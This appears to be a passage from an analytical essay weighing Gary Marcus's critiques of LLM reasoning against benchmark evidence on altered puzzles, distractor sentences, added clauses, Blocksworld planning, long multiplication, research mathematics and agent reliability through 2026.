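One of the original puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the other by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to match, two of the counts must reach zero, so their difference must have been a multiple of three from the start. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. In the unpuzzle there are 15 purple chameleons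 instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and every chameleon ends up maroon.

OpenAI's o1 answered the unpuzzle correctly, but its reasoning was strange. It worked through the argument about multiples of three, found that the argument no longer ruled out the outcome, and concluded that the outcome was possible. It never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

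On the full set, GPT-4o solved 75% of the puzzles but only 20% of the unpuzzles. The figures were 87% and 60% for o1, and 88% and 74% for its successor, o3. To find out whether the models could handle the easy logic, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the unpuzzles to new settings, for example by replacing chameleons with football fans. The table gives the percentages solved in this subset.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
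|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models tested on this subset did better when the unpuzzle no longer resembled the famous original. If the unpuzzles were simply unclear, a new setting with the same logic should not have helped much. The models' written solutions also suggest that the original puzzles misled them. Of o1's 97 solutions, 38 contained material carried over from the original puzzle, and 22 of those reached a wrong answer by reproducing the original solution almost exactly.

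A defender could argue that the models treated the change as a misprint and answered the puzzle the questioner seemed to intend. Some people would do the same, but they would usually mention the change, and the models sometimes gave the old solution without mentioning it. The new settings are also an imperfect control, because o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the first drafts and may have used phrasing that suits language models. With the rewording, o3 solved about three more of the 64 puzzles.

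Even so, the unpuzzle results are better evidence of imitation than anything in GSM-NoOp, and they include reasoning models. Yan, Xu and colleagues built a similar benchmark in *Recitation over Reasoning*, subtly altering the conditions of elementary problems to detect models that recite solutions from their training data. But the effect in the unpuzzles depends on a famous original, and the problem about Oliver's kiwis isn't based on one. The unpuzzles therefore show that models sometimes imitate remembered solutions, but not that they did so in Apple's test.

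### Distractions in longer texts

Other experiments have added much more than one irrelevant sentence. According to The Decoder's *Irrelevant input causes LLM failures*, Chatziveroglou and colleagues tested 13 models and found that irrelevant context reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 62.5%. The number of calculation steps in a problem had little effect on how easily a model went wrong.

Malek and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models. They generated arithmetic word problems about people who own, eat and exchange food, then mixed in 60 sentences about people with no part in the question, such as one saying that someone is generous and likes to share. They counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was right. On average across four versions of the test, which had between one and six irrelevant people, the extra sentences lowered o1's score from 45% to 36% and DeepSeek-R1's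 from 68% to 39%. Each version contained only 20 problems, so the figures for any single version are rough.

A remark about a stranger's generosity contains no number to subtract, and few readers would think it changed the sum. Ambiguity therefore does not explain these losses, but length might. Malek's team found that models sometimes failed to use an essential statement when irrelevant ones surrounded it. In the kiwi problem, however, o1-mini used all the relevant facts but also used an irrelevant one.

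## Longer problems, planning and proof

Marcus's remaining evidence was that LLMs get worse as problems get bigger. In 2024 this was true of most models, though not of the strongest one in the Apple study. By 2026 the leading models could do multiplications as large as those he had cited and solve many planning problems far larger than his examples. The debate is now about how the models improved, because Marcus counts some of the methods as his own.

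### Adding one clause, then two

Mirzadeh and colleagues lengthened their problems by adding conditions that affect the answer. In one question, a call from a phone booth costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs 6 + 25 = $31. An added clause cuts the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. A second clause takes 25% off any bill above $10, which leaves $18.

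The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Model | Standard problem | One clause added | Two clauses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

Gemma2-9b-it lost almost half its score, GPT-4o lost seven points and o1-preview lost nothing. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that o1-preview was robust at every level of difficulty. Marcus did not mention this result when he recommended the paper. In Apple's tests, adding an irrelevant sentence lowered o1-preview's score, but lengthening the calculation did not.

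The small models' decline is real and hard to attribute to arithmetic slips alone. The ICLR Blogposts analysis points out that extra clauses require more arithmetic, so slips accumulate even when the model sets up every step correctly. But Gemma2-9b-it got 97.1% of its written equations right on the two-clause problems. At that rate, it would still answer 79% of problems correctly after eight operations, whereas its actual score was 41.8%. Most of its errors must have come from choosing the wrong calculation.

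Apple also found that scores varied more as problems got harder, but this is weaker evidence. Mirzadeh and colleagues took it as a sign that matching patterns gets harder on difficult problems. However, chance alone makes scores vary more as accuracy falls towards 50%, where the standard deviation reaches its maximum of 5 points on a 100-question exam.

Gemma2-9b-it's spread doubled, from 3.0 points on the standard exams to 6.0 on the two-clause ones, where chance predicts a rise from 4.1 to 4.9. Whether that excess is meaningful depends on the number of questions per exam, which the paper gives as 100 for every version. If the two-clause exams had only 50 questions, chance alone would produce a spread of 7.0 points, and the model's scores would vary less than chance predicts, as they did on the standard exams. The averages in the table are much less sensitive to exam size, so they are safer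 to compare.

The Apple team also tried to fix the weakness by fine-tuning Phi-3.5 on 10,000 one-clause problems, generated from 50 templates that were not in the test. The model got slightly better at one-clause problems and worse at two-clause problems. Putting one-clause examples in the prompt did not help either. The researchers inferred from these results that more training data would probably not improve reasoning, but added that the question needed further research.

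One small model, Phi-3.5, is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The 10,000 problems came from 50 templates, with about 200 versions of each, so the experiment tested repetition more than variety. It also tested only one kind of training. In the same appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the o1 models may owe their better scores to improved training data and further training, which is hard to reconcile with the inference from Phi-3.5.

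### Planning

The planning results that Marcus showed came from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order. The standard set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 moves. "Mystery" Blocksworld keeps the same problems but disguises the vocabulary, and a further version uses random strings.

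| Test | Best LLM without long reasoning | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Random strings | about 0% | 37.3% |
| 110 larger problems, plain wording | not tested | 23.6% |

The larger problems had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 moves, and o1-preview succeeded mostly on the shorter ones. When Valmeekam's team made 100 of the small problems impossible, the model identified only 27 as impossible and produced a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in the three sets of 600, taking about a quarter of a second per problem.

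Marcus cited the decline on larger problems. The disguised problems change only the names, so they are a closer test of formal reasoning as he defines it, and o1-preview's 45-point drop on them supports him more directly. But accuracy on those problems also rose from under 5% to over 50% in one generation of models. Valmeekam and colleagues called o1's performance a "quantum improvement" and thought a cap on its reasoning might be limiting it.

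Later models did much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, GPT-5 solved 205, and the best of three conventional planners, with half an hour per problem, solved 234. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231 and GPT-5 solved 152. Renaming cannot change the conventional planner's score, because the planner ignores what names mean.

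Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a disguised puzzle, such as Sokoban, from its structure, so it may have drawn on remembered strategies. But it never recognised four of the eight domains, and in those it solved only seven fewer problems in total when the names were disguised. This effect is much smaller than the one Kambhampati's group had found in o1-preview.

These results also show that a decline on larger problems doesn't prove that a system lacks formal reasoning. The conventional planner is fully symbolic, yet it failed on 126 of the 360 problems because it ran out of time or memory. It doesn't return invalid plans, though, whereas an LLM may, and the totals don't show this difference. It also needs far less computing power.

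Some later models did poorly. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues ran 50 Mystery Blocksworld problems three times. Working alone, Gemini-3-flash solved 97% and GPT-5.4 solved 33%. The much smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% across four planning tasks on which GPT-5.4 averaged 28%, so GPT-5.4's low score may owe more to how the team ran or graded it than to its ability. Spatial planning remains harder. On the easy level of *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of topological puzzles, GPT-6 Astra completed 82% of the planning tasks, while people completed almost all of them.

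### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

Marcus's arithmetic example has held up worst. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported that GPT-4o struggled to multiply even four-digit numbers and o1 struggled beyond nine digits. By June 2026, three models in *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check by sanand0 (2025, since updated), got every product right up to nine digits, five times out of five.

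In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) ran a harder test, in which models multiplied numbers up to 20 digits long. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so no model can have memorised the answers. Multiplying one such pair by the schoolbook method takes 400 single-digit multiplications. Mohsenvand treats calculators and code as a separate approach, which suggests that the models worked without them. The models' only errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

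Apple researchers returned to the subject in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. They gave reasoning models puzzles of adjustable size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero, even when the prompt supplied the method. Marcus asked in the title of a post whether this was "a knockout blow for LLMs" and noted that conventional software had solved the puzzle in the 1950s. Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written with Anthropic's Claude Opus, that n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, too many for the models to write out within their limits. He also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, which invalidates the results for those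 puzzles. The length limit explains only part of the Tower of Hanoi result, because accuracy was already falling at sizes where the full answer would have fitted.

### Research mathematics in 2026

Research mathematics, unlike school problems and puzzles, has no known methods to follow, and AI systems' results on it were still mixed in early 2026. That February, a group of mathematicians posted ten questions from their own unpublished work for a test called First Proof and kept the answers encrypted. AI systems solved some and gave faulty proofs for others.

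In September, OpenAI settled the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reported that the company had put thousands of AI agents on the question. They proved that a smoothly forced fluid can reach infinite speed in the equations. The objections were about the result's significance. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) said that it seemed to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof but had so far learned little from it.

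In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which much of theoretical computer science relied. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. In 3-SAT, each variable must be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met, and each condition offers up to three alternatives. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the method without human input. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

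Lean is a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The models, not Lean, chose the steps and came up with the algorithm. People quickly extracted and simplified the 3-SAT idea, which shows that it did not depend on Lean.

A checker can also help a model produce a proof. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, ten thousand independent attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, and the checker can find it without anyone having to read ten thousand long manuscripts. A model can also repair drafts that the checker rejects, and developers can use the checker's verdicts in training. A correct proof therefore doesn't show how reliably the model reasons on its own.

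This was roughly Marcus's response. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) commented on a batch of results from 6 October, before the 3-SAT work. He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the failure rate, the training or whether the model had worked back and forth with Lean, which he called a symbolic system. He wrote that the results could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that would not carry over to other fields. Allowing the first possibility is a considerable concession two years after the Apple post, and his request for a failure rate is fair.

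### Was it scale, or symbols?

Marcus had already claimed some of the credit for reasoning models. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argued that their gains came partly from writing and running program code, which is symbol manipulation. His opponents can reply that training LLMs to reason at length achieved what he had doubted any method compatible with LLMs would achieve. People use "scale" to mean four different things, and separating them helps in judging between these accounts.

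Larger pretraining (more text and more parameters) did little by itself to help models solve the planning problems of Corrêa and colleagues. GPT-3.5 solved none, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 of 360 but none when the names were disguised. These results fit Marcus's view, as does an experiment described in the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?*, in which small models given standard training scored below 1% on four-digit multiplication whether they had 2 layers or 12.

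The effects of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and of longer computation at answer time are harder to separate because developers introduced them together. GPT-5 had both and solved 205 of the 360 problems, a large improvement that Corrêa's team attributes to training for reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated far more reasoning when the names were disguised, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens (pieces of text), apparently to compensate for the missing cues.

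The evidence on external tools favors Marcus. When La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate Mystery Blocksworld problems into a formal language and pass them to a conventional planner, its score rose from 33% to 100%. Gemini-3-flash gained almost nothing from the same arrangement because it already scored 97% without the planner.

These results favour Marcus on pretraining, but the planning scores without tools count against him on the need for tools. He could say that a model that plans without tools has learned to manipulate symbols internally, but he would then be conceding that training an LLM can produce that ability, which he doubted in 2024.

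Mohsenvand built a hybrid system in which a small language model works through a sum on a digital sheet, seeing three cells at a time, while ordinary code moves the view and writes down the digits the model chooses. Only 2,446 views can occur, and the model gets every one right. Mohsenvand proved that the system must therefore be exact on numbers of any length, provided the surrounding code is correct. He also proved that no finite set of tests can give this assurance in general for a model that rereads its own earlier steps, as reasoning models do. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong sums looked like its right ones. A hybrid can thus offer a certainty that a high score cannot. This is a good argument for symbolic machinery, but it is narrower than the claim that progress requires it.

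### Reliable agents

Marcus did not set a standard of reliability for his forecast about agents, but the Remote Labor Index can serve as one. The index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

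Fable 5.2 would still disappoint a client who hired it more often than not. Epoch AI, a research group, reached a similar conclusion in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), after giving six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% when Epoch's staff graded its work against that standard. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings.

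So Marcus was right that reliable agents would not arrive quickly, at least for work of this kind. He also made the stronger claim that they could never be built on this foundation, which is hard to maintain after a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months. The faults Epoch found also do not closely resemble the one he blamed. Choosing a weak idea or stopping too early is a failure of judgement, and a system that applied every formal rule perfectly could still do either.
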